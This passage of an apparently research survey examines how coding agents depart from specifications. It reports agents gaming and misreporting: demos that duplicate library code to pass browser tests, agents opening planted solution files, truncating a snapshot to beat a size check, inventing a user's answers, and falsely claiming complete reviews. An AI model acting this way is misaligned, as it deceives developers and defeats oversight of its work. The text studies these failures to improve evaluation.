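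The random programs cover only part of the C language and, like those in the torture suite, are all valid. Regehr also considers the 11 faults basic mistakes that nobody would find in a serious compiler.

### Code that gets worse as it grows

All of these tests run a program and check the result. People who commission software usually also want to be able to change it later, and a program can pass every test while becoming harder to change.

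*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making agents extend their own code. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and then another three languages. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it. The specifications describe only how the program should behave, so the agent chooses the internal design.

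The researchers calculated two measures of quality at each stage. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. For a function $f$, let $CC(f)$ be its *cyclomatic complexity*, which roughly counts the separate paths through it, and $SLOC(f)$ its number of lines. Its weight is

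$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{SLOC(f)}.$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and two functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 200, 20 and 20, so erosion is 200/240, or 83%. Most changes to this program will probably involve the large function, where one mistake can affect many features.

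Erosion rose from the first stage to the last in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agents never saw the tests, so this decline can't have come from fitting code to the tests. It seems to happen when agents are asked for one feature after another and never for a better structure.

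The agents' code was on average about twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. It also declined faster per step, but that comparison is less reliable because each stage adds a whole feature to a small program, while some of the human projects had two million lines, where a single change barely changes the average.

A prompt listing wasteful coding habits to avoid initially reduced erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36% in three GPT models. In two of the three, however, quality still declined from stage to stage, and the share of stages passing every test fell by 2.4 points on average. Even without that prompt, no model completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages.

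It is less clear whether the decline in structure causes later failures. In the chains that Cuadron and Gupta built, correct agent code was about as easy to build on as human code, whereas undetected mistakes were associated with a much larger drop in completion rates. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model they tested, completed 96.5% of requests when no earlier request in the chain was still failing, and 78.1% when three or more were. Some chains are harder than others, so the mistakes don't explain all of that difference. Still, in short projects, undetected mistakes seem to be a bigger problem than poor structure.

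### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Project maintainers judge correctness and structure together when they decide whether to accept a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real reported problems and succeed if their changes pass automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

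Maintainers don't always agree, so they also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided the approval rates for AI changes by 0.68, so that an approval rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the success rate was 24 percentage points higher when judged by the tests than when judged by the maintainers.

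Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed faults in behaviour they were supposed to cover. The models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally could. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may be quite different now.

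A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make slow software faster. More than a third of the changes modified tests, but only one in nine included a performance test. The study found no association between including a test and acceptance. In most of the accepted changes that came with tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer that the change made anything faster.

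## Do agents work to the request or to the check?

Many of the programs that failed hidden tests were probably honest attempts. But an agent can also fail by dropping part of a clear request once it knows how someone will check its work. Distinguishing these two kinds of failure requires an unambiguous request, a test suite without mistakes, and an inspection of the finished code as well as its score. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment with all three.

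### One table, rebuilt eighteen times

The Microsoft researchers asked agents to rebuild a data table from the company's Fluent UI library. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the arrow keys. The original uses the web framework React, and the new version had to use a different framework, Angular. The agents could read the original's source code, about 5,800 lines, which served as the specification and left little doubt about how the table should behave. They also had to structure their code as a library of reusable parts that other developers could build into their own applications, and the instructions ruled out "monolithic demos".

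The 222 tests operate the table in a web browser. They can't run on a library alone, so they need a demo, a small application that uses the library to display tables. The original passes all 222. An agent that ran the tests learned each test's name and whether it passed, but never saw the code.

In the first condition, the agents had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In the second, the agents could run the tests as they worked but were warned to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, they could run the tests and got no such warning. In each condition, GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5.

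| Model and condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Parts bypassed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests and warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, tests and warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

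Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, but had never tried the table in a browser. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". With access to the tests, all but one run scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, GPT looked at the test tool's help text once but never ran the tests.

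The last column comes from an audit of the code. The tests can't distinguish sorting done by the library from sorting done by the demo, so Ma and colleagues checked which of the two contained the code for selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation. In 12 cases, the library had code for the feature, but the demo used its own copy and never called the library's. In another 8, the library had no working code for the feature. These 20 cases came from 7 of the 12 runs with access to the tests.

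To confirm the audit, the researchers used *no-op ablation*, replacing the library's code for one part at a time with code that does nothing and repeating the tests for that part. In a Claude run that scored 222, disabling the library's resizing code made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. In a GPT run with the same score, all 29 still passed because the demo did the resizing itself. The ablation showed that the library's code for all 12 duplicated parts was unused.

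A developer who installed that GPT library would get resizing code that the tests had never run. Another GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file instead of a library, though the agent reported a finished set of standalone parts and 222 passing tests.

Even the Claude runs that kept a working library neglected things the tests didn't cover. Without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 files of unit tests per run and the package file needed to publish the library. None of its six runs with the tests produced either.

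### Three runs per condition

The results for Claude suggest that the warning helped, since two of three runs bypassed the library without it and none of three did with it. But if the warning had no effect, both bypasses would still fall in the group without it one time in five. The prompt without the warning also differed in telling agents to use the tests to verify their work, and to stop once the tests passed and they had covered what the task required. For GPT, the warning had no visible effect on the runs that used the tests.

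The difference between the models has slightly better support. All five GPT runs that used the tests bypassed the library, compared with two of Claude's six. If both models were equally likely to bypass it, there would be about a 4.5% chance that the seven runs that did so included all five GPT runs. But this was a single task, and each model used its own default prompts and tools, so the result may not apply to other work.

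Comparing runs with and without the tests also doesn't show how much of the bypassing came from seeing the tests and how much from having to build a demo for them. None of the agents without the tests built a demo, so they had nowhere to put a second copy of the code. The researchers later wrote a small application for each of these agents' libraries so that the tests could run. Ma and colleagues argue that a competent engineer knows a demo should use the library. That is a fair criticism of the agents, but it doesn't separate the two causes.

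A developer could prevent this failure by running the tests on an application that the agent can't edit. Only code in the library could then make them pass. The developer would have to specify in advance how other programs call the library, which takes some work.

### Honest tests and reward hacking

Ma and colleagues say that their agents were not reward hacking, because a correct library passes every test and the agents couldn't read the tests' code. This rules out some explanations, such as a faulty test that forced the agents to depart from the request.

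But reward hacking can occur even when the tests are correct, if the score leaves something out. These tests measured how the table behaved, not whether anyone could reuse it. For a customer who needs a library, the Claude library that passed 189 tests is worth more than the GPT demo that passed 221 but included no library. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup-table compiler were rare in *SpecBench*, but a demo with its own sorting code can pass these tests without one.

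The paper isn't consistent about whether the agents understood what they had failed to deliver. Its discussion describes copying the behaviour into the demo as "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy", but then considers the possibility that they didn't understand. In one GPT run that bypassed three parts, the agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew. But a Claude agent that planned to match every test name exactly went on to deliver a working library, so such plans don't reliably predict the result.

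### Vague and specific warnings

A warning not to treat tests as the goal doesn't specify what an agent should avoid. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured how much it helps to give more specific instructions. They took 89 command-line tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, made to look as if it had been left there by mistake. Software recorded whenever an agent opened these files. Five models attempted every task under five versions of the prompt, and the table shows the share of runs in which a model opened at least one of the files.

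| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be a leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

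(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

The rates from runs without a warning are hard to interpret. In those runs, a note in the folder described its contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which is hardly deceptive. A log entry also shows only that an agent opened a file, not that the contents helped it. But agents may also have gamed tasks in ways the software didn't record, so Roth and colleagues consider their rates a lower bound on reward hacking.

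The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer can't name a leak that nobody has noticed. It reduced how often four of the models opened the files by 43% to 54%, but they still did so in one in nine to one in four runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often after the warning. In one run, it considered whether using the reference solution would be an exploit and concluded that it was "valid problem-solving".

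Once the prompt mentioned an information leak, the rates for the other four models fell below 6%. So most of these models will avoid a shortcut described in the prompt, but many runs still take one that the prompt doesn't mention. A very narrow rule can also fail. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and an agent can pass only by departing from the description. The models did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. An agent might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date and the tests are right, but it should then tell the user about the contradiction. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models gamed at most 2% of the tasks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the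 other three but gamed ImpossibleBench the least, so a model's use of one kind of shortcut does not reliably predict its use of another.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

Agents may also search for an answer that isn't in plain view. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) chose 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, that developers had later solved. Gui removed the later versions of the code, blocked network access and gave the agents read-only access to files. Eight models attempted each task three times with the same tools and instructions.

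Nearly every model tried to find the existing solution instead of working one out. The agents usually began by analysing the code and started searching when they got stuck. Some searched more widely after each failed attempt. The two tasks on which no model searched were among the easier ones. Because Gui selected hard problems, the results don't show how common this is in everyday work. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested for comparison, showed almost none of this behaviour. It inspected installed software only in a task where that was a normal part of the repair.

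Whether such a search violates the request depends on what the request is for. Someone with a broken driver would be pleased if an engineer found that others had already fixed it. In training or an exam, passing is supposed to show that the model can solve the problem, so finding an existing answer defeats the purpose. A search outside the project can be a problem for ordinary users too. Gui points out that on a developer's own computer, it could reach other projects and passwords.

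### How agents describe unfinished work

A developer who wasn't watching the agent work usually learns what happened from its closing report. Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. Zhang used a model to look for *overselling*, messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session's records supported.

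Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own. It classed the overselling as severe in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively, because the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a broken tool, which returned empty answers. The agent invented the answers and saved them as the user's decisions. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page.

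The sixfold difference between the two collections shows how much the rate depends on the users, tasks and models. The judge assessed each session by its worst moment, so a claim still counted even if the agent corrected it three messages later. But misleading omissions were hard to detect, and the judge may have missed some.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure by having people read the records. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat, and 37.2% contained a false or unsupported claim. The two studies share some data, so they don't fully confirm each other. In a separate set of disputed claims that agents had later retracted, 69% overstated success. Much of the work in these cases was real. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to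 the wrong repository.

The mistakes also tend to be in the agent's favour. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. A developer can therefore trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

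Real sessions vary too much to measure how often agents leave feasible work unfinished and hide it, so Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In each run, an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a payment service, and explain how it scoped the review. All the files fit within the models' context windows, and the researchers planted one to four faults in each collection. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. They collected 1,140 runs from twelve models.

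| What the agent did and reported | Share of runs | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About two thirds of the reviews were incomplete, and four fifths of those were misleading. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most faults, but their users knew the review was partial. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review gave their users no such warning, and they missed faults 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

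The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review laborious, and simpler collections hadn't reliably produced the behaviour. The rates therefore apply more to long, tedious reviews than to coding in general, but they are still relevant to agents that work unattended for days.

### What a false report does to the outer loop

A developer with time for only a few checks needs to know where to look. Like a gate, the agent's report helps only if it separates complete work from incomplete work. In OverclaimBench, 32.1% of all reviews opened every file. Among the 988 reviews that disclosed no gap, the share was

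$$\frac{366}{366+622} \approx 37\%.$$

So reviews whose reports disclosed no gap were only five percentage points more likely to be complete than reviews overall. If agents had disclosed every gap, every review with no disclosed gap would have been complete, and the developer could have checked only the reviews that needed more work.

False reports can also make the outer loop's feedback misleading. Suppose an agent reports that the contacts importer can now merge duplicates automatically, but never connects the new code to the button. The trial users don't use the feature, and the developer concludes that nobody wants it. But the feature didn't work in the version they tried, so the developer may change the specification when the problem was the unfinished work.

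The error also affects later sessions, because they rely on the earlier report and may build on a part that doesn't exist. Yang and colleagues add that a judging model that accepts an agent's claims without checking them may reward the report instead of the work, and training on its scores may reinforce inaccurate reporting. When a user noticed the problem, dealing with it took on average 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

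A second agent can catch many false claims if it has the log of what the first agent did. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a checklist based on the errors they had seen, and it found 87% of the unfaithful claims. About 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But this check compares the report with the log, not with the specification. If the agent that wrote program B truthfully reported that all ten tests passed, the report would be faithful, but the second phone numbers would still be missing.

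### Habit, prompt or ability

Agents might depart from the request because the prompt was unclear, because they couldn't do the work, or because training had taught them to. The prompt matters, since specific warnings nearly eliminated most models' use of planted answers. But unclear instructions can't explain everything. In *Building to the Test*, every run had the same explicit request for reusable parts, and GPT-5.5 bypassed the library even with the warning. The OverclaimBench prompts didn't pressure agents to claim success and invited them to explain the scope of their review. Gui gave all the models the same instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference between Claude and the others.

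Lack of ability is harder to rule out. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a library that passed all 222 tests, so it was able to build the whole library. GPT-5.5's best working library passed only 173, so it may have moved behaviour into the demo because it couldn't make the library pass the remaining tests. Lack of ability would explain the bypass but not the reports of a complete library.

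In OverclaimBench, the agents could have read all the files, and to disclose a gap they only had to keep track of which ones they had opened. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose an incomplete review. Requiring agents to delegate work to subagents helped them cover more files, but for each model, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

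Difficulty does seem to encourage shortcuts, since both Roth and colleagues and Gui saw more of them on harder tasks. But shortcuts aren't always a last resort. After the general warning, half of the agents that opened planted files opened their first one within the first quarter of the run.

The remaining explanation is training, which none of these experiments varied. Gui argues that the models learned to search for answers because their training environments leaked them. This would explain why they kept searching when there was nothing to find, and one model did reason that benchmarks sometimes leave the solution behind. But a model could also have learned that from published discussions of benchmarks. And if the tasks were easier for Claude Opus 4.8, it had less reason to search.

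Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce false reports. Graders may reward a convincing summary without checking the work, so that admitting the work is unfinished scores lower. Or the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did what they reported, so the reward never distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. Better graders would help with the first problem, while the second calls for tasks that agents often fail to complete.

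OpenAI has given some support to the explanation based on graders. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but nobody knows how they would have behaved without this training, so the figure doesn't show that it had no effect. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same long tasks, with graders who see only the final report for one copy and the full log for the other. It would then compare how often each copy discloses unfinished work.

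## Can the specification itself be turned into a score?

If a score measured exactly what the user requested, an agent that worked to raise the score would also be working to fulfill the request. Developers try to approximate this by deriving the score from the text of the request. They can write a test for each requirement, translate the requirements into formal logic, or have a language model judge the work against the text. All of these methods involve interpreting the text, which can add requirements or omit some that the user stated.

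### Tests that demand too much

A test can reject work that the specification allows, or accept work that the specification forbids. A test that accepts every program never makes the first mistake, but it is useless. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research showing that the correctness and strength of model-written tests must therefore be measured separately.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tests that reject good work in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks take their tasks from real projects and use tests that the original developer wrote to confirm one particular fix, though other fixes can be just as good. In one task, a date-selection form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the bug report asked for the crash to stop. The test requires the code to return "0-0-0" for such input, a value the report never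 mentions. A programmer who returned the submitted values, as the form already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

For each task, Aggarwal and Hu asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether the tests would pass every reasonable fix that a competent developer could write from the description without seeing them. They counted a task as *overspecified* only if both models answered that some reasonable fix would fail. They flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

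To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen only the test requirements that the description left open, then reran 2,186 changes that had failed the original tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more changes through, they also forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. There, 29% passed, and most of those passing changes came from five tasks. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of overspecification than the 61% alone. Some passing changes may still be wrong in the parts that the looser tests no longer check.

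Human reviewers have found similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the tasks that models often failed, which made up about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct work. The share for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, since models are more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests.

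OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. Both figures include tasks whose tests are too weak as well as tasks whose tests are too strict. In one task, the instructions show a table-of-contents line that begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. The engineers examined only the 286 tasks that a first filter had flagged, so they may have missed other broken tasks.

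*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), another audit of the same benchmark, also looked for tests that require behaviour, names or files that the instructions never state. Even a skilled agent can't reliably guess such details. In one task, two agents followed the instructions to use a folder's name and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, a step the instructions don't mention.

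A test can even require an agent to reply in a particular language when the user did not. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the expected one and also searches the agent's reply for certain strings. The search, unlike the database comparison, depends on the language of the reply, so an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail because it reported the result in French.

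These errors also affect METR's comparison of tests with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR asked maintainers only about changes that had passed the tests and assumed they would have rejected the rest. If they would have accepted some of those, the true difference between the two success rates is smaller than the 24 percentage points METR measured.

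### Tests that demand too little

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error. They took 4,487 runs that had passed every test in five coding benchmarks, including Verified and Pro, and searched each for violations of the task description. They found violations in 1,545 of the runs, or 34.4%. Counting those runs as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

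The search works as follows:

1. An auditing agent splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover.
2. It reads the submitted code and writes a test for each requirement that the code seems to break.
3. It runs the new test on the submitted code and on the benchmark's reference solution. The test counts only if the submission fails and the reference passes.
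4. A second agent compares the test with the task description alone and rejects it if it demands anything the description doesn't.

The last two steps guard against different mistakes. A model that writes tests from the description may give them the wrong expected results, and running them on the reference solution usually exposes this. But a test based only on the reference would fail solutions that differ from it in harmless ways. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier method that looked for any difference in behaviour from the reference, and reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the changes that differed.

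Some of the violations were deliberate. In one task, the agent had to produce a compressed snapshot, and the test checked that it was smaller than another file. When the snapshot was too large, the agent's code cut it to one byte less than the other file, which made it impossible to decompress. Other violations look like oversights. One program let users assign values to a list in reverse order, but failed if the values came from the same list. It overwrote numbers it still needed, so reversing 1, 2, 3 gave 1, 2, 1.

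It is debatable whether the second program violates its description, because the description mentioned reverse order but not this case. Yao and colleagues classify some implied requirements as faults in the description and don't count them against the agent. The 34.4% therefore depends on their rule for which requirements to exclude, and a model applied that rule.

Benchmark graders outside software repositories have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) audited 82 of the grading programs in Agents' Last Exam and confirmed that 27 accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. One, for a transaction-processing task, compares five totals and gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

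Faulty tests can still be good enough for comparing agents. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found 28 defective tasks, most often because the instructions and the check didn't match. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points between the original and repaired versions, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (a correlation of 0.958). Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of a few bad ones. It doesn't help an agent working on a single project, because its gate may require it to pass every test, including the wrong ones.

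### Changing the text or the test

When a test requires something that the specification omits, the developer can loosen the test or add the requirement to the specification. *Relic* (2026) sensibly proposes that an evaluation may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If a specification asks for support for all valid JSON files, the hidden tests can fairly include an unfamiliar JSON file, but not a file in another format, such as YAML.

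While building their chains of requests, Cuadron and Gupta had models look for behaviour that the tests required but the specifications left out, and they rewrote 294 specifications where the models found some. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 75 of these tasks without seeing the tests. Technical failures cut short the attempts on the other 219, so the results don't show how many of the rewrites worked.

Adding requirements to a specification can give away the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that overly long lists of requirements often transcribed the reference solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) rates such text from 0 to 3, where 0 means that it only names the interface, 1 that it describes behaviour, 2 that it explains the mechanism, and 3 that someone could almost copy the solution from it. Text with a high rating spoils a benchmark, and a developer who writes it has already written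 most of the program, which was Gonzalez's objection to detailed specifications.

*FeatureArc* (2026) describes how the feature should behave in one document and lists the names, constants and error messages that other code needs in a separate contract. This would prevent failures caused by unstated names without telling the agent how to build the feature. The researchers still excluded five tasks after manual checks found that their tests required unspecified behaviour.

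Agents can't yet reliably derive the checks from a specification. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four coding agents written specifications and a correct implementation, and asked them to build programs to detect violations. None built faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Each agent's rate of detecting violations was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than its rate of building faithful checks. Their false alarms came from checks that required more than the specification did, a mistake human test writers also make.

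Having several agents implement the same specification can reveal gaps before anyone writes tests. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026), three implementers converted databases from one system to another. They agreed on every decision that the specification settled, and their disagreements helped reveal twelve gaps. Three of these gaps caused outright errors, each made by only one implementer, and adding a single rule to the specification fixed each error. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because agents based on similar models may fill a gap with the same guess.

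### One sentence in temporal logic

Someone who wants to avoid guesses altogether can translate the specification into a formal language. Suppose the description of the contacts importer includes the sentence "Replace the old address book, but back it up first." *Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Let $r$ be true at the step where the program replaces the address book, and $b$ at a step where it makes a backup. The sentence becomes

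$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}\,r \;\wedge\; (\neg r \;\mathbf{U}\; b).$$

The first part requires the program to replace something at some point ($\mathbf{F}$ is short for "finally"). The second requires it not to replace anything until it has made a backup ($\mathbf{U}$ is short for "until"). The sequence "back up, import, replace" satisfies the formula, while "import, replace, back up" violates it, although both contain the same actions.

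A reward that depends only on the current state and action, known as a *Markov* reward, can't distinguish these sequences unless the state records whether a backup exists. If the program stores its backups on another machine and keeps no record, the state just before replacement is the same with or without a backup. Rewarding the replacement then encourages the agent to do it without a backup, and penalising it discourages the agent from doing it at all. Adding a separate reward for backing up doesn't solve the problem, because without discounting, the two rewards have the same total in either order.

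Some tasks defeat every Markov reward even when the agent can see the whole state, as in Abel and colleagues' example, where the only forbidden combination was action 2 in both of two states. To see why, suppose that the agent visits both states equally often whatever it does. Let it earn $x_1$ or $x_2$ for its action in the first state, and $y_1$ or $y_2$ in the second. If the three acceptable combinations are equally good, then

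$$x_1+y_1 = x_1+y_2 = x_2+y_1.$$

The first equality gives $y_1=y_2$, and the second then gives $x_1=x_2$, so the forbidden combination, $x_2+y_2$, earns the same reward as the others. This happens because the reward scores each choice separately, while the rule concerns their combination. The order of a backup and a replacement also depends on both actions together.

The usual solution is to give the agent a memory. A program converts the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that moves between a few states as events happen. For the backup rule, it needs these transitions:

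| Memory | After a backup | After a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No backup yet | Backup made | Failed |
| Backup made | Backup made | Done, with a reward of 1 |

With this memory added to the state, a Markov reward works again. But the reward is still sparse, since the agent gets nothing until it finishes. Developers can give earlier rewards for progress through the automaton, for instance when the agent makes the backup.

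Such memories can become very large. Ten independent rules that each require remembering one yes-or-no fact can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and thirty can produce more than a billion. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of basic statements in the formula, according to Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. Their method avoids building the automaton.

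Instead, a neural network called the *predictor* reads everything the agent has done so far and estimates the probability that it will satisfy the formula. In the backup example, this probability should be higher if the agent has already made a backup. The network that chooses actions receives the current state and the predictor's internal features, which serve as a learned substitute for the automaton's memory. In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, this method did better than methods that build the automaton. It also handled a rule that requires doing one thing exactly as many times as another, which no finite automaton can represent.

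Brozovich and colleagues prove that the substitute is good enough under certain conditions. One is that any two different memories must lead to probabilities of success more than $4\epsilon$ apart, where the predictor's error is at most $\epsilon$. If the error is 0.02, having a backup must change the agent's chance of success by more than 0.08. This condition may fail early in training, when the agent hardly ever succeeds with or without a backup. The method also gives extra weight to unusually high rewards, but if every attempt fails, there is still no difference in reward to learn from.

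A language model can write a reward with some memory directly from ordinary text. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward for choosing the next subtask and another for carrying it out. The first can depend on the previous subtask, and Qian, Diaz and colleagues prove that this structure can express more than a single reward that depends only on state and action. In their experiments, agents using it also followed written instructions better. For the importer, such a reward could favour replacing the address book right after a backup. But if the program imports the new contacts in between, the previous subtask is "import", and the reward can't take the backup into account unless the state records it.

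### What a proof leaves open

A formal specification also allows a computer-checked proof that a program satisfies it for every possible input, whereas tests cover only a sample. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* notes that researchers have built several benchmarks for such proofs, mostly consisting of single functions with specifications already written. It examines whether the approach can extend to real software spread over many files.

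Writing the rules formally can also expose contradictions. If one rule requires the importer to keep every phone number and another allows only one per contact, no program can satisfy both for a contact with two numbers, so any attempt to prove that a program follows the rules will fail.

But a proof covers only the rules somebody wrote. Suppose the developer formalises "merge duplicates" as a rule that no two entries in the result share a name. A program that always returns an empty list provably obeys it. The developer then adds a rule that every phone number in the original file must appear in the result. This excludes that program and program B, which drops second phone numbers. But program D, which drops photographs, still satisfies both rules for every possible file, as does a program that gives everyone's phone numbers to a single contact.

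The backup formula has a similar problem. It doesn't require the backup to be recent, so a program could satisfy it with a copy from last year. Most people would understand "back it up first" to mean making a copy that includes the latest contacts. The developer can add that condition, but has to notice that it is missing, and the proof can succeed without it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes this *requirement gap*, between what people intend and what they write down, from a *model gap*, between the environment they assume and the real one. For example, a proof that the importer always makes a backup may assume that a disk keeps everything it reports as saved. The paper argues that nobody can generally certify that either gap has closed in an open, changing system. Agents can also widen the requirement gap by inventing rules, such as deleting entries more than thirty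 days old. If an agent writes both the program and its formal specification, the proof may confirm that the program follows the invented rule.

Luu reports in *Agentic testing* that agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties. More capable provers would make proofs easier to obtain, but someone would still have to read the theorem and decide whether it covers what matters to users.

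### Learning the weights from comparisons

Many objectives are trade-offs that are hard to write as strict rules. A model can turn a description of such an objective into a reward, as GPT-4 did in Eureka, but Eureka then tests its rewards in a simulator and revises them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a two-stage method for cases where trials are dangerous or expensive, such as giving insulin to diabetes patients.

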